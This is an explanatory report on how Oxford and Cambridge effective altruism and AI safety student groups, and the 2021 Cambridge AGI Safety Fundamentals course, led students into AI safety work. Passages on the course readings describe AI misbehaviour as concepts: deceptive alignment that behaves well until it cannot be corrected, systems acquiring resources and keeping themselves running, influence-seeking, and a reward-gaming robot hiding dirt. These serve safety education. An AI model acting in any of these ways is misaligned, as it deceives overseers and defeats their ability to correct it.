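# Oxford and Cambridge student effective altruism groups as routes into AI safety work

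## The groups and what counts as moving into AI safety

Since the late 2010s, student groups at Oxford and Cambridge have encouraged students to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The earliest groups were part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good, including through choice of career. From 2022, students and recent graduates also set up groups devoted only to AI safety. A reading course that began in Cambridge in 2021 grew into BlueDot Impact, an international training organisation. It is hard to tell how many people the groups brought into the field, and harder to tell how many would have entered it anyway, partly because the groups have shared so many people and premises.

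### Effective altruism and AI safety work

Effective altruists compare causes before choosing one. The University of Melbourne's effective altruism club, in its listing with the student union UMSU, gives the usual tests as importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little work others already do) and tractability (how far extra work would help). The resulting causes vary widely. Imperial College Union's *Effective Altruism* lists malaria and factory farming alongside pandemics and "misaligned advanced AI", meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend.

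The case for working on AI safety uses the same three tests. If future AI systems could outmatch people and act against them, they might harm everyone alive and prevent later generations from existing, so the stakes are enormous even if the probability is modest. Very few people worked on the problem when effective altruists took it up, so one more capable researcher could plausibly make a difference. The case is weakest on tractability, because nobody could show in advance that research or policy would reduce the danger. Someone who thinks such systems are unlikely, or who gives little weight to people not yet born, can apply the same tests and still prioritize malaria.

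Here, AI safety work means paid or funded technical, governance or support work whose main aim is to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. Technical work includes finding out whether a model behaves differently when nobody is watching, or building controls that work even if it does. Governance work covers laws, standards and checks on whether countries keep international agreements. Support work includes running the organisations and training schemes that the other two depend on. A machine learning engineer who makes a product more accurate is not counted, even at a company with a large safety team.

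### How the groups descend from one another

Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, began in Oxford in 2009, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *About CEA*. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours followed in 2011, as did the Centre itself, an umbrella for the two, whose founders came up with the term "effective altruism" while setting it up. According to *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, attention in Oxford moved beyond charity to living ethically in general around the soft launch of 80,000 Hours that February. In 2014, the vast majority of donations through Giving What We Can still went to global health and development, the University of Oxford (2022) reports. But students have little money to give and about forty years of work ahead of them, and the question of which career to choose was the one that could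 later lead them to AI.

Both Oxford organisations had student chapters. Giving What We Can's *Oxford Chapter Term Review*, apparently from autumn 2013, describes a term of talks and fundraising. Sixty-five people heard Rob Mather of the Against Malaria Foundation, and 25 heard Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can. The committee measured its success by new recruits and pounds raised, and the review does not mention AI. It compares turnout with that of "80k:Ox" a year earlier, so Oxford already had a separate 80,000 Hours group.

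EA Oxford is probably the successor to those two chapters, though this is inferred from what happened in Cambridge. No founding date has been found. In a 2023 recruitment notice, EA Oxford called itself one of the longest-running effective altruism groups in the world. By then it had two externally funded organisers, a student committee and several small working groups, including one on technical AI safety. It remains a registered student society.

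Cambridge's history is better documented. St John's College, Cambridge's *St John's Effective Altruists* states that the college has had an effective altruism society since 2012. A Giving What We Can team was active in the university by May 2013, when its members questioned the philosopher Peter Singer for Giving What We Can's *Interview with Peter Singer* (2013). A later notice on Talks.cam, the university's listing of talks, invited students to a launch party at Downing College, where the local branches of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours would merge with a third society, Future of Sentience Cambridge, to form EA Cambridge. The notice gives the date as Friday 28 April, which fits 2017, but no year. The name may be a little older, since Talks.cam's undated *Q&A with Peter Singer* belongs to a series already called "Effective Altruism: Cambridge". Giving stayed strong after the merger.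 According to the Talks.cam notice for *Giving 10%*, an EA Cambridge discussion, 140 Cambridge students had taken the pledge.

In 2021 the Cambridge group began to expand into separate projects. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) started in April to promote research on existential risks, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, mainly through a summer research fellowship. That year organisers in Cambridge also ran the first reading groups on AI safety, a course soon known as AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks). Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC was incorporated on 30 September, according to Companies House's overview of Meridian Impact CIC. A CIC, or community interest company, is a British legal form for businesses that serve a public purpose. The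 company could employ people, which is difficult for a student society.

All three changed names or split within a few years. In December 2022 ERA, then short for the Existential Risk Alliance, announced that it would take over the summer fellowship and that CERI would return to being a student group. ERA's fellows at first worked on nuclear war, pandemics and extreme climate change as well as AI. ERA moved its focus to AI safety and governance in 2024 and now also runs programmes in AI security and biosecurity. The people who had run AGI Safety Fundamentals and a sister course on alternative proteins founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 to work only on courses. Effective Ventures was BlueDot's legal sponsor for a time. Escape the City's *Effective Ventures Foundation* lists 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism among the other organisations Effective Ventures sponsored. The Cambridge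 company became Meridian Impact CIC in May 2024.

The groups devoted to AI safety had different origins. In Oxford, students started one in January 2022 inside an existing AI society. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* presents this as a deliberate choice over launching from an effective altruism group. The OxAI Safety and Governance team became independent in summer 2024 as the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI), according to its *About Us* page. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), which dates from September 2022, stayed closer to the effective altruism network. Hannah Erlebach, its only full-time organiser until the following summer, offered members the use of the Meridian Office, where EA Cambridge also worked. In early 2025, co-director Harrison wrote in *What I Love About AI Safety Fieldbuilding at Cambridge* that a new member of the leadership team would be employed by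 Meridian Impact CIC, the company that began as Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC.

| Organisation | City | Start | Parent or origin | Present or last known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Oxford | Oxford | Unknown | Probably the Oxford chapters of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours | Registered student society |
| EA Cambridge | Cambridge | April 2017 (year inferred) | Merger of three student groups | Open to students and non-students |
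| CERI | Cambridge | April 2021 | Project at the University of Cambridge | Student group after December 2022 |
| Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC | Cambridge | September 2021 | EA Cambridge | Active as Meridian Impact CIC |
| ERA | Cambridge | Fellowship 2021, separate body December 2022 | CERI | Active, mostly in AI safety |
| BlueDot Impact | Cambridge, then London, now San Francisco | Reading groups 2021, organisation 2022 | AGI Safety Fundamentals | Active, 20 staff |
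| Oxford AI safety student group | Oxford | January 2022 | An Oxford AI society | Continued by OAISI |
| CAISH | Cambridge | September 2022 | Meridian Impact CIC employs its staff | Active |
| OAISI | Oxford | Summer 2024 | OxAI Safety and Governance team | Active |

People also moved between these bodies. EA Cambridge's *Our Committee* lists Olivia Benoit, who mainly ran CERI, and Robert Harling, who managed EA Cambridge's community before becoming director of the Meridian Office. ERA's list of former research managers includes Dewi Erwan, now chief executive of BlueDot Impact.

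### The route from a first talk to a job

A former organiser in Oxford describes the plan in *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*: talks and socials bring people in, those who are interested choose to join reading groups and research projects, and the group then speeds up their careers. Making the job at the end explicit gives four stages: hearing of the problem, learning the arguments, trying some research and getting a job.

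The student groups do most of the work of introducing people to the problem of AI safety. EA Oxford has done this through weekly talks followed by pizza, a stall at the freshers' fair and individual conversations about careers. AI may be one of several causes discussed at these events, whereas OAISI and CAISH lead with it.

Students usually learn the arguments by joining an introductory fellowship, a free discussion course that lasts about six to eight weeks and seldom pays participants. OAISI's early 2025 fellowship took two hours a week for six weeks. A facilitator led each cohort of five to eight people, who did all the reading during the sessions. After three weeks on the fundamentals, they took either a technical or a governance track. EA Oxford and EA Cambridge have run similar courses on effective altruism as a whole, and BlueDot Impact teaches AI safety online to anyone it admits,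 wherever they study. OAISI sends beginners to BlueDot's material.

Students who want to try research need a supervisor, and the Cambridge organisations do the most to provide one. CAISH runs MARS, a part-time programme that pairs small teams with experienced researchers, while ERA runs a full-time summer programme with a stipend. OAISI tells students who know the basics to apply to MARS and similar schemes elsewhere. CAISH covers much of the route into AI safety work. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *CAISH Full-Time Leadership* lists early outreach as well as research and training for people who are further along.

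The groups have least control over the last stage, because governments, research institutes and AI companies do most of the hiring. A student group can at best make somebody a stronger candidate. Some programmes now aim to help people at this stage. In April 2025 Meridian and CAISH ran a one-week programme to help people turn research ideas into proposals that a funder might accept. It was meant for those who had already finished MARS, ERA or a similar programme and who, in the organisers' view, had got stuck before reaching full-time research. BlueDot Impact now makes grants to people who are changing careers.

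Few people need all four stages. A doctoral student in machine learning may skip straight to a research project, and a civil servant may need only the arguments.

### Entrants, counterfactual entrants and British students

An entrant is someone who was not doing AI safety work before contact with a group or programme and was doing it later, whether or not the contact caused the change. This excludes people who attended and became interested but never did safety work, and researchers who already had a safety job when they took a course.

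Fellows on a paid summer programme do funded safety research for eight weeks, but they count as entrants only if they continue in such work after the fellowship. Otherwise, every fellowship would have a perfect record by definition. A full-time organiser at CAISH does support work and so counts, although this means that a network that mainly hired its own members could report many entrants while adding few researchers. The employer's name alone is not enough to decide whether a job counts. EA Oxford's notice lists recent graduates at the Alignment Research Centre, which works on AI safety, and at the UK Civil Service, where most jobs are unrelated to it.

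Anna, an invented student, reads mathematics at Cambridge. She first hears about AI risk in EA Cambridge's introductory fellowship, takes BlueDot Impact's online course over the winter, joins a MARS team and spends the summer at ERA. That autumn she starts a job at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Each of the four programmes can truthfully list her among the alumni it helped into the field, so adding up their lists would count her four times. A hundred students like her would appear as 400 published successes.

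A counterfactual entrant is someone who would not have entered AI safety work without the group or programme. If half of the hundred would have entered anyway through a lecturer or a podcast, the other 50 are counterfactual entrants, an eighth of the total on the lists. Student effective altruists were making this kind of adjustment for donations long before they applied it to careers. In its 2013 review, the Oxford chapter recorded one event that raised over £3,000, but counted only about £1,500 of that as money that would not otherwise have been given.

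Even honest counterfactual claims cannot simply be added together. If Anna needed all four steps, and would have become an actuary if any one had been missing, each programme can correctly say that she would not have entered without it. One person is then again claimed four times. If instead the BlueDot course and a local reading group would have served her equally well, she would still have got the job had either one been missing, so neither gets any credit, although she needed one of the two. The solution, for a question about the groups as a whole, is to imagine that none of them existed and count each person once. That still leaves out speed, which was one of the Oxford organiser's aims. A student who would have entered anyway, but enters two years sooner because of a group, is not a counterfactual entrant, but the field has gained two years of work.

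Real careers look like Anna's. James Lester, for example, joined EA Cambridge's introductory fellowship in his first year as an economics undergraduate and later became the group's president. He grew worried about extreme AI risks through the effective altruism community in 2022 and held an ERA fellowship in 2024. According to OAISI, he is now its president while studying for a master's degree at Oxford. EA Cambridge, ERA and OAISI could each claim some credit for his path into AI safety.

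A British student here means a student of any nationality at a British university. This includes a Brazilian at Oxford but excludes a British citizen at Harvard and an American who comes to Cambridge only for a summer fellowship. The organisations' headline totals are therefore not counts of British students who moved into AI safety. ERA has supported more than 200 researchers, but they came from over 30 countries and some worked on nuclear security or climate change. BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives a figure of more than 10,000 people trained, but this covers biosecurity as well as AI and includes people from anywhere with an internet connection.

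## How the effective altruism groups led students toward AI safety

EA Oxford and EA Cambridge usually gave students readings on AI only after teaching them to compare causes and to take future generations seriously. Students mostly planned their careers separately, over coffee or on weekends away.

### Fairs, talks and pizza

The groups looked for new members at the freshers' fair, where student societies set out stalls for new arrivals. *Optimizing activities fairs* argues that most effective altruism groups prepare too little for it, given that it is one of the only times in the year when all the incoming students will happily give out their contact details. Oxford's fair also draws students from later years. The aim of a stall was to collect email addresses, so that the group could later offer students a coffee, a talk or a place on its fellowship.

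Many of the talks had nothing to do with AI. Two recent ones listed by EA Oxford were about the evolution of sentience and about charitable giving, with Rob Mather again among the speakers at the second. In *Running EA Oxford Socials*, an organiser recalls that familiar formats such as board games drew more people than inventive ones, and that having the vegan pizza ready before anyone arrived greatly improved retention. EA Cambridge's programme, apparently for autumn 2025, included short talks with dinner on Wednesdays, coworking at the Meridian office on Saturdays and career chats with the committee. A student could attend these events for a term and learn very little about AI, but would still hear about the fellowship.

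### The introductory fellowship

The fellowship was the first place where students reliably encountered the case for working on AI. In 2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism revised the syllabus with Huw Thomas, a former leader of EA Oxford, and two others. EA Oxford, EA Cambridge and groups at Stanford, Yale, MIT and Brown piloted it with about 200 students in total (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2020). The Centre posted the course on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in early 2021.

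*Running Program Sessions*, an undated guide for facilitators, follows nearly the same order as the published course. Participants read for about three hours a week and then met for 90 minutes. The first two weeks covered global poverty, chosen as an approachable place to start, and introduced expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. In one exercise, half the cohort chose between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. The other half chose between 100 certain deaths and a 10% chance of 500 deaths. These are the same choice in different words, and the gamble saves 450 people on average, but people often choose the certain outcome in the first version and the gamble in the second. The lesson, for students who accepted it, was that a risky project can be worth more than a safe one.

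In the third week, students discussed whether animals matter morally. The fourth week introduced longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Students considered whether they would save 100 people today by burying toxic waste that would kill thousands in 200 years, and whether it would matter if the waste leaked after 2,000 years instead. Week five covered existential risk. AI came up in week six, under the heading of emerging technologies, after students had already encountered most of the premises of the argument for working on AI safety.

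That week's AI content was fairly small. *Part 6* of the version on the Forum had three essential readings. Two were on AI, an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper on why AI might threaten humanity and a statement of the views of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds effective altruist causes. The third covered biological risks. If each of the eight parts counts equally, AI made up about a twelfth of the essential course. Readers could also have a free copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and those who used it needed only Piper's article on AI. In *Emerging Technologies*, the EA Handbook (2021) listed five optional entries under AI and two under biosecurity. The facilitators' guide's discussion questions for that week include whether an altruist with a time machine should try to change history and what might happen in the next 200 years, but none mentions AI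 by name.

Students who wanted more could take a longer course. In 2020, 179 people took EA Oxford's In-Depth Fellowship, which moved online during lockdown. Will Payne's *How to run Remote IDF*, a guide for its discussion leaders, lists eight weekly topics, including moral uncertainty and population ethics, but none is entirely about AI. EA Cambridge's *EA In-Depth Programme* let participants help choose what to discuss. From 2021 Cambridge also had a separate course on AI safety, which may be one reason the general courses did not need to cover the subject in much more depth.

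AI is still a modest part of the general courses. *Effective Altruism Oxford's Arete Fellowship* (2026), a notice posted on the Oxford Mathematical Institute's website in January 2026, advertised EA Oxford's current introductory course. The organisers especially wanted to recruit mathematicians, whose rigorous thinking they considered useful for problems such as reducing risks from AI.

| Course | Date | Place of AI |
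|---|---|---|
| Introductory fellowship on the EA Forum | 2021 | Most of one part in eight |
| EA Oxford's remote In-Depth Fellowship | 2020 | No week of its own in eight |
| EA Cambridge's In-Depth Programme | 2024 | One of nine optional topics |
| EA Cambridge's introductory fellowship | Probably early 2025 | One week in six, shared with a lesson on updating beliefs |
| EA Cambridge's project-based fellowship | Probably autumn 2025 | One of five discussion weeks, before a research project |
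| EA Oxford's Arete Fellowship | Notice of January 2026 | One of seven listed topics, over six weeks |

Most people who started an introductory fellowship probably went no further. *Intro fellowship as retreat* puts the share who engage with effective altruism afterwards at 2–10% for university groups in general. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2021) recorded 1,082 fellowship participants across all groups and online programmes in the first quarter of 2021, up from 310 the quarter before, though it suspected that the earlier count was incomplete. At those rates, about 20 to 110 of the 1,082 would have stayed involved, across all causes and countries. The Centre saw a gap between finishing a fellowship and taking significant action, and it tested a career workshop with four university groups to help close it.

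### One-to-ones and career mentoring

EA Oxford had been working on the same gap for some time through one-to-one conversations with students. In *Guide to Successful 1-1s*, Thomas (2018) told committee members how to run them. At the first, a friendly coffee, the organiser asked about the student's degree, corrected any misconceptions about effective altruism and suggested a workshop. The organiser then emailed the student things to read. If the student had shown an interest in one cause, the organiser might send an article about it and another about a different cause that might do more good.

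A second conversation, which Thomas called a mentor one-to-one, went further into the choice of cause. Thomas recommended asking what the student considered the most pressing problem in the world, rather than whether they had thought about the question, since anyone could say yes to that. The organiser was to ask about plans after graduation only once the student seemed to have thought enough about causes. This order mattered because a mathematician who starts from the most pressing problem may well end up considering AI, instead of the finance jobs they would probably hear about if they first asked which jobs suit mathematicians.

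Students came across AI itself mostly in the reading they took home. Thomas's reading list covered global health, animal welfare and the long-run future, and one of the seven items on the long-run future was 80,000 Hours' profile of AI safety. Organisers could also lend students one of six books, including *Animal Liberation* and *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines more intelligent than people. They called it a loan to give themselves a reason to get in touch a couple of months later, but they did not much mind whether the book came back. Thomas believed the right book could account for most of the good a conversation did.

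Thomas later started the Student Career Mentoring Program while on a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism that also paid for leading EA Oxford, according to the Centre's *CEA update, Q4 2020* (2021). During lockdown the programme ran alongside the In-Depth Fellowship, and mentors called participants throughout the eight weeks. Payne said around 75% of fellows had taken part in the mentoring or soon would, and told discussion leaders to assume that most of their group were planning a career in effective altruism. The mentoring therefore served people who were already quite committed. It could help them choose between causes, but it is poor evidence that the groups could interest students who had not cared before. At the end of 2020 Thomas moved to the Centre to advise university groups on strategy, which gave methods developed in Oxford a much wider reach.

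### Retreats and conferences

On a retreat, students spent a few days with people who already worked on the problems they had been reading about. Organisers elsewhere in the movement have described similar retreats. *Intro fellowship as retreat* describes a four-day retreat for eight students and four organisers, with four professionals joining for one day. In *We Ran a “Next Steps” Retreat for Intro Fellows*, the organisers say that paired conversations with professionals helped, as did talks on overcoming fear and impostor syndrome. They thought meeting people who worked in these careers made the careers seem less strange.

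A Cambridge mathematics graduate, who had been to more than 20 of the Cambridge group's events in a year, told the Centre what one of the group's retreats led to. Through contacts he made there, he got to know effective altruists in London, attended the movement's EA Global conference and a workshop on rationality, and had careers coaching from 80,000 Hours. He also went to a workshop called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. He wrote that changing his plans and working on AI safety now felt "much more plausible and OK on an emotional level". By the end of 2020 he had completed a visiting fellowship in AI alignment, though he was also considering a well-paid job from which he could donate.

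His account suggests that friends and familiarity influenced him as much as arguments did, and that the Cambridge group mattered largely because it led him to other organisations. But the Centre chose to publish it as an example of success, and most people who went on a retreat probably did not go on to four more programmes. Conference figures are even weaker evidence about careers. After the online EA Student Summit in 2020, 94% of the mentoring participants who answered a survey intended to take a significant step within six months, but these steps included pledging to give to charity as well as changing career.

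### How the Centre graded its 2019 grants

The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to find out whether the groups' work changed what people did. Its Community Building Grants paid organisers to work on local groups, and for its 2020 review it surveyed 145 members of groups that had received ten major grants in 2019. It judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruist ideas. It rated the group's expected influence on the person as weak in 64 of those cases, moderate in 19 and strong in 3.

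Its anonymous examples make the grades harder to interpret. The strong case was a technical researcher at an organisation concerned with the long-term future. A group retreat had led this person to workshops and coaching, and they thought contact with the community had made them more likely to work in the field. The moderate case was a student planning a master's degree and then a doctorate, who would probably have followed a less valuable path without the group. The weak case was someone working at an organisation close to effective altruism, who would not even have considered the job without the group.

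By their own accounts, the person in the weak case owed more to the group than the researcher in the strong case did. The researcher had only become more likely to enter the field, whereas the other person would never have looked at the job without the group. The Centre's grades must therefore also reflect something else, most likely how much good it expected each career to do. So the 64 weak cases could include many people whose jobs the groups changed, and the people in the three strong cases might have chosen the same careers anyway.

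Only about 2% of those surveyed were strong cases, but this is not a reliable success rate for ordinary members, because people who had acted on the ideas were probably more likely to reply, and fewer people filled in the survey than the Centre had expected. The results also do not show how many people moved into AI safety. They combine ten grants and every cause, with no separate figures for Oxford or Cambridge, and someone who took a job in global health could count as much as an AI researcher. The Centre thought its later grants were somewhat more promising.

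### Persuasion and deference

Groups that try to change students' careers may persuade them of conclusions they have not properly examined. They may also reward students for accepting a view because respected people hold it. CEvans, a full-time organiser at EA Oxford, commented on a study of how machine learning researchers responded to papers about AI risk, and objected to what looked like a presumption that the papers were right and only their framing needed work. Many of the researchers seemed to know the basic arguments and still reject them. CEvans, who admitted to having only skimmed the interviews, wanted to know why, and found it suspicious that effective altruists gave so little credit to experts outside the movement.

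The groups' materials lend the criticism some support. Thomas compared the organiser to grease that reduces friction, and suggested giving students who were stuck on the arguments for longtermism more articles in favour of it. *Running Program Sessions* includes discussion questions with the answers already filled in, such as an emphatic yes to whether we should prioritise as a doctor overwhelmed by casualties would. In 2021 neither of the essential readings on AI was by a sceptic. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Post intro fellowship guide to running and planning* tells organisers to judge an activity by whether it will make members more motivated or more able to enter a high-impact career, a test by which a student who studies the arguments carefully and rejects them looks like a failure.

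But organisers had considered the danger. Thomas told committee members not to attack students' views or try to win arguments, and to point people toward good reading instead of lecturing them. Facilitators were to make clear when they were giving their own opinion and, if everyone agreed, to ask why they might all be wrong. In the session on animals, they were to explain that the programme was not meant to convince anyone of particular moral views. In its syllabus, the Centre likewise asks participants to think for themselves about which ways of helping work best.

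How well these instructions worked depended on the facilitator, who was often a student not much older than the participants. Some deference is unavoidable, since a first-year cannot check the technical case for AI risk in a week. Payne suggested that discussion leaders look for expert consensus when stuck on a hard question. On AI, though, that advice is open to CEvans's complaint, because students first have to decide which experts count.

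The most direct safeguard is to have students read opposing arguments. In its six-week fellowship in early 2025, EA Cambridge set aside the last week for doubts and some of the strongest counterarguments to what students had read. When it advertised the fellowship that autumn, the first five weeks had the same titles, but the sixth was now a coworking session for students' own research projects.

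## The Cambridge reading course of 2021

Students who finished an introductory fellowship and wanted to learn more about AI had few options. In Cambridge in late 2020, the only regular activity on AI safety was a discussion group, run by Jamie Bernardi, whose members read a paper or blog post and met to talk about it. Plenty of people wanted to join, but newcomers often came only once, because they could not follow the conversation and it was unclear whether they needed to know any machine learning. Experienced members did not get much out of it either, because they kept having to explain the same basic ideas and how useful they found a meeting depended on who turned up. Even the regulars had large gaps in their knowledge, and the gaps differed from person to person.

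Beginners elsewhere were no better off. The usual advice in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers post their work, or to ask a researcher for a conversation. The forum had no reading order, and beginners could not easily tell important posts from half-finished ideas. In conversations, researchers had to spend time explaining the basics, and only people confident enough to ask benefited. Bernardi later wrote in his Cambridge college's magazine that getting to the forefront of the field had taken him four years, and that a faster way in was "sorely needed".

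### From a conversation to an open course

In November 2020 Dewi Erwan discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, who offered to put together a syllabus. Erwan was at one time executive director of EA Cambridge, according to the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022). Ngo had studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford, taken a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge and worked as a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind. He told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu that he then spent a year at Cambridge on a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning before moving to OpenAI. At DeepMind he had found people more confused than he expected about what AGI meant and what the arguments about existential risk were based on, two questions that a syllabus for beginners also had to address.

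As Bernardi remembers it, the original aim was only to prepare people for the Cambridge reading group. But Erwan and Ngo first tried the syllabus on people who could teach it to others. Ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world signed up for a pilot that ran for seven weeks between January and March 2021. Ngo led one cohort of five, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher whose work was on the syllabus, led the other.

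Ngo borrowed the format from effective altruism fellowships and filled it mostly with existing essays, papers and lectures, partly because he had no time to write many new ones. An earlier project called RAISE had tried to produce its own AI safety course and failed. In November 2021 one of the people behind RAISE compared the two projects and was surprised to conclude that money, time and senior staff explained little of the difference. Using existing material mattered more, because it let the Cambridge organisers put their effort into running the course.

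Ngo revised the syllabus substantially after the pilot, and in late May 2021 the organisers opened applications to anyone, anywhere. Erwan expected about 50 applications. The organisers have reported receiving both 268 and 258, and Bernardi later recalled 230. Erwan thought lockdowns might partly explain the high number, since they had made people keener on online programmes. The organisers promoted the course on AI safety mailing lists and through effective altruism groups, so most people who heard about it probably already knew something about the subject. They accepted 168 participants, about as many as their 28 facilitators could take.

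### What the participants read

The first weeks of the course covered why people worry about advanced AI, and the later weeks mostly covered what researchers proposed to do about it. The closest surviving record of that year's readings is probably the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, another group's adaptation of the Cambridge syllabus. Ngo's later versions of the syllabus keep nearly the same order of topics.

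The first week covered what AGI would be and how people might build it. One required reading was "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the AI pioneer Rich Sutton, who argues that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. If Sutton is right, companies may produce very capable systems without understanding how those systems work.

In the second week, participants learned two ways in which an AI system could end up with the wrong goal. If engineers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera detects no dirt, the robot may learn to push the dirt under a rug. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment, because the engineers rewarded the wrong thing. If the engineers correctly reward the robot for clean rooms, but it always fills its bin along the way during training, it may instead learn the goal of filling its bin. In a tidy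 house, it would then look for things to put in the bin. This is a failure of inner alignment, and it is harder to notice because the robot behaved correctly in training. In a later version of the syllabus, Ngo compares it to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them caring directly about other things that used to help with that.

The same week included a paper by Nick Bostrom on why the wrong goal could be dangerous. He argues that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to acquire resources and to keep itself running, since it can achieve little once switched off. Such a system could therefore come into conflict with people without hating them.

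Participants then looked at how such failures could add up to a catastrophe. One worry was deceptive alignment, in which a system with the wrong goal understands that it is in training and behaves well until nobody can correct it. Another was that AI systems might come to seek influence in society, much as companies seek profit. In one exercise, participants considered what stops companies from misbehaving catastrophically and which of those restraints would also work on AI.

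The fourth and fifth weeks covered ways of training AI with human help. In reward modelling, people compare examples of a system's behaviour and say which they prefer. A second program learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. The method works only as well as people can judge the results, and the fifth week covered proposals for dealing with this problem. One was to break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Another was debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, in the hope that the judge can spot a flaw more easily once an opponent has pointed it out. Participants who wanted a challenge could describe a task on which a large team has little advantage over one brilliant person, and explain why dividing it up does not help.

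The sixth week covered research that might fundamentally change how people do AI. Topics included interpretability, or working out what is happening inside a neural network, and the mathematical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field. The last week was on governance, though participants more interested in policy could join cohorts that spent the final three weeks on it. The next round offered a fuller governance course, with eight weeks of readings and a four-week project, for two to four hours a week (*AI Governance Course*).

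The readings mostly made the case for taking AI risk seriously, though they left some room for doubt. In one first-week exercise, participants considered how the prediction that people will build AGI with transformative effects might turn out false. A required reading also discussed whether people would build AI that pursues goals at all, but Ngo made it optional in autumn 2021. A participant from the pilot, who had not found that reading very convincing, did not mind the change, but pointed out that the week's remaining required readings all assumed that AGI would have large-scale goals. Until the readings showed that the question was open, this person had never considered that AGI might lack such goals. Ngo agreed that the question was important and added a reading on it by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Erwan still wondered whether there should be a separate programme that weighed the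 arguments for and against AI safety, since the course mainly introduced the arguments in favour.

### How the sessions worked

The course began in mid-July with an introductory talk by Ngo for people who knew little machine learning. Each week for the next seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and then met their cohort on Zoom for 90 minutes. There were 28 facilitators, five of whom led two cohorts each, for a total of 33 cohorts averaging about five participants.

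The organisers tried to fix the old reading group's main fault by grouping people with similar experience. They ranked participants and facilitators by knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career stage. They took 15 participants of similar rank at a time, with three facilitators to match, and used a scheduling program to find three meeting times that split them into cohorts of five. A beginner could then ask a basic question without holding up a doctoral student. The scheduling went badly because the website that collected people's availability did not work for anyone in India and confused people in California about which day they were filling in.

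Facilitators could attend a one-hour workshop, where they discussed good practice and acted out a difficult discussion. They also had a guide with tips and questions for each week. Few of them were experts in machine learning. The organisers roughly classified 11 as having the skills of a computer science undergraduate, 13 as having machine learning skills but no PhD, three as having a PhD in the subject, and one as a professional. The 15 who returned a feedback form had, on average, read about two thirds of the core readings before the course began. Because the organisers did not need a researcher for every cohort, they could expand the course much faster, but participants sometimes had to work through hard material with someone who had only just read it.

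After the discussions, participants could spend about ten hours over four weeks on a project of their own. Many liked having a deadline and a reason to start, but wanted more time, a collaborator or more help from an expert. The organisers announced the details only around the sixth week, and a talk on planning useful research came when the projects were nearly over. Some participants never finished a project.

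Erwan blamed many of these mistakes on not having built a proper team. Some cohorts did well, but others lost all their participants. The two online socials drew about ten people each, although participants often said that meeting others was one of the best things about the course. For the next round, the organisers recruited a team and offered facilitators £800 each.

### What the 2021 figures show

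| Group | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted participants | 168 | 63% or 65% of applicants, depending on the total used |
| Attended at least three quarters of the discussions | About 120 | 71% of participants |
| Returned a feedback form by mid-November | 83 | 49% of participants |
| Facilitators who returned a form | 15 | 54% of facilitators |

The attendance is impressive for a free online course in the middle of summer. Bernardi has since put average completion across BlueDot Impact's courses at about 75%, compared with roughly 20% for large open online courses. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the Cambridge model, because its participants had applied and been selected, whereas anyone can register for an open course on a whim. But meeting every week with four other people who have done the reading also gives participants a good reason to do it, and many of them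 mentioned this.

On the feedback form, participants estimated how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety, and how likely they had been before the course. The average rose by 10.5 percentage points, from 57.5% to 68%, which the organisers described as a 10% increase. If all 83 respondents answered and their estimates were accurate, this would amount to about nine extra careers in AI safety. But people are poor at predicting their own careers, and a respondent who moved from 60% to 70% had not necessarily done anything differently.

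The average respondent recalled having been more likely than not to go into AI safety even before the first session. Bernardi also says that most people who took the course over the years had already read a book or a few blog posts on the subject. Most participants therefore cannot have discovered AI safety through the course, though it may have helped them act on an existing interest.

Of those who returned a form, 42% (about 35 people) had become more concerned about the risk from AI, 49% had not changed their view, 5% (about four people) had become less concerned and 4% were unsure. Some of those who were more concerned said they had been struck by how few people worked on the problem and how few concrete plans existed for solving it. Those who were less concerned tended to feel that they understood the subject better, but had also noticed how much the researchers disagreed.

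The organisers asked about "before" and "after" on the same form because Erwan suspected that people applying for a place would exaggerate their interest in a safety career, which would have made any later rise look too small. Asking afterwards removes that incentive but relies on memory, and people who have just given up much of a summer to a course may prefer to remember having learned a lot from it. A bigger problem is that half of the participants did not reply, probably including most of those who dropped out. If the non-respondents' plans did not change at all, the average rise across everyone the organisers accepted would be about five points.

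In the course survey, participants gave their facilitators an average of 8.4 out of 10, the discussions 7.8 and the readings 7.5. The exercises averaged only 5.7, mainly because facilitators seldom brought them up. The survey also found that many participants were still confused about inner and outer alignment, which the course had introduced in its second week. Organisers used these results to improve the next round.

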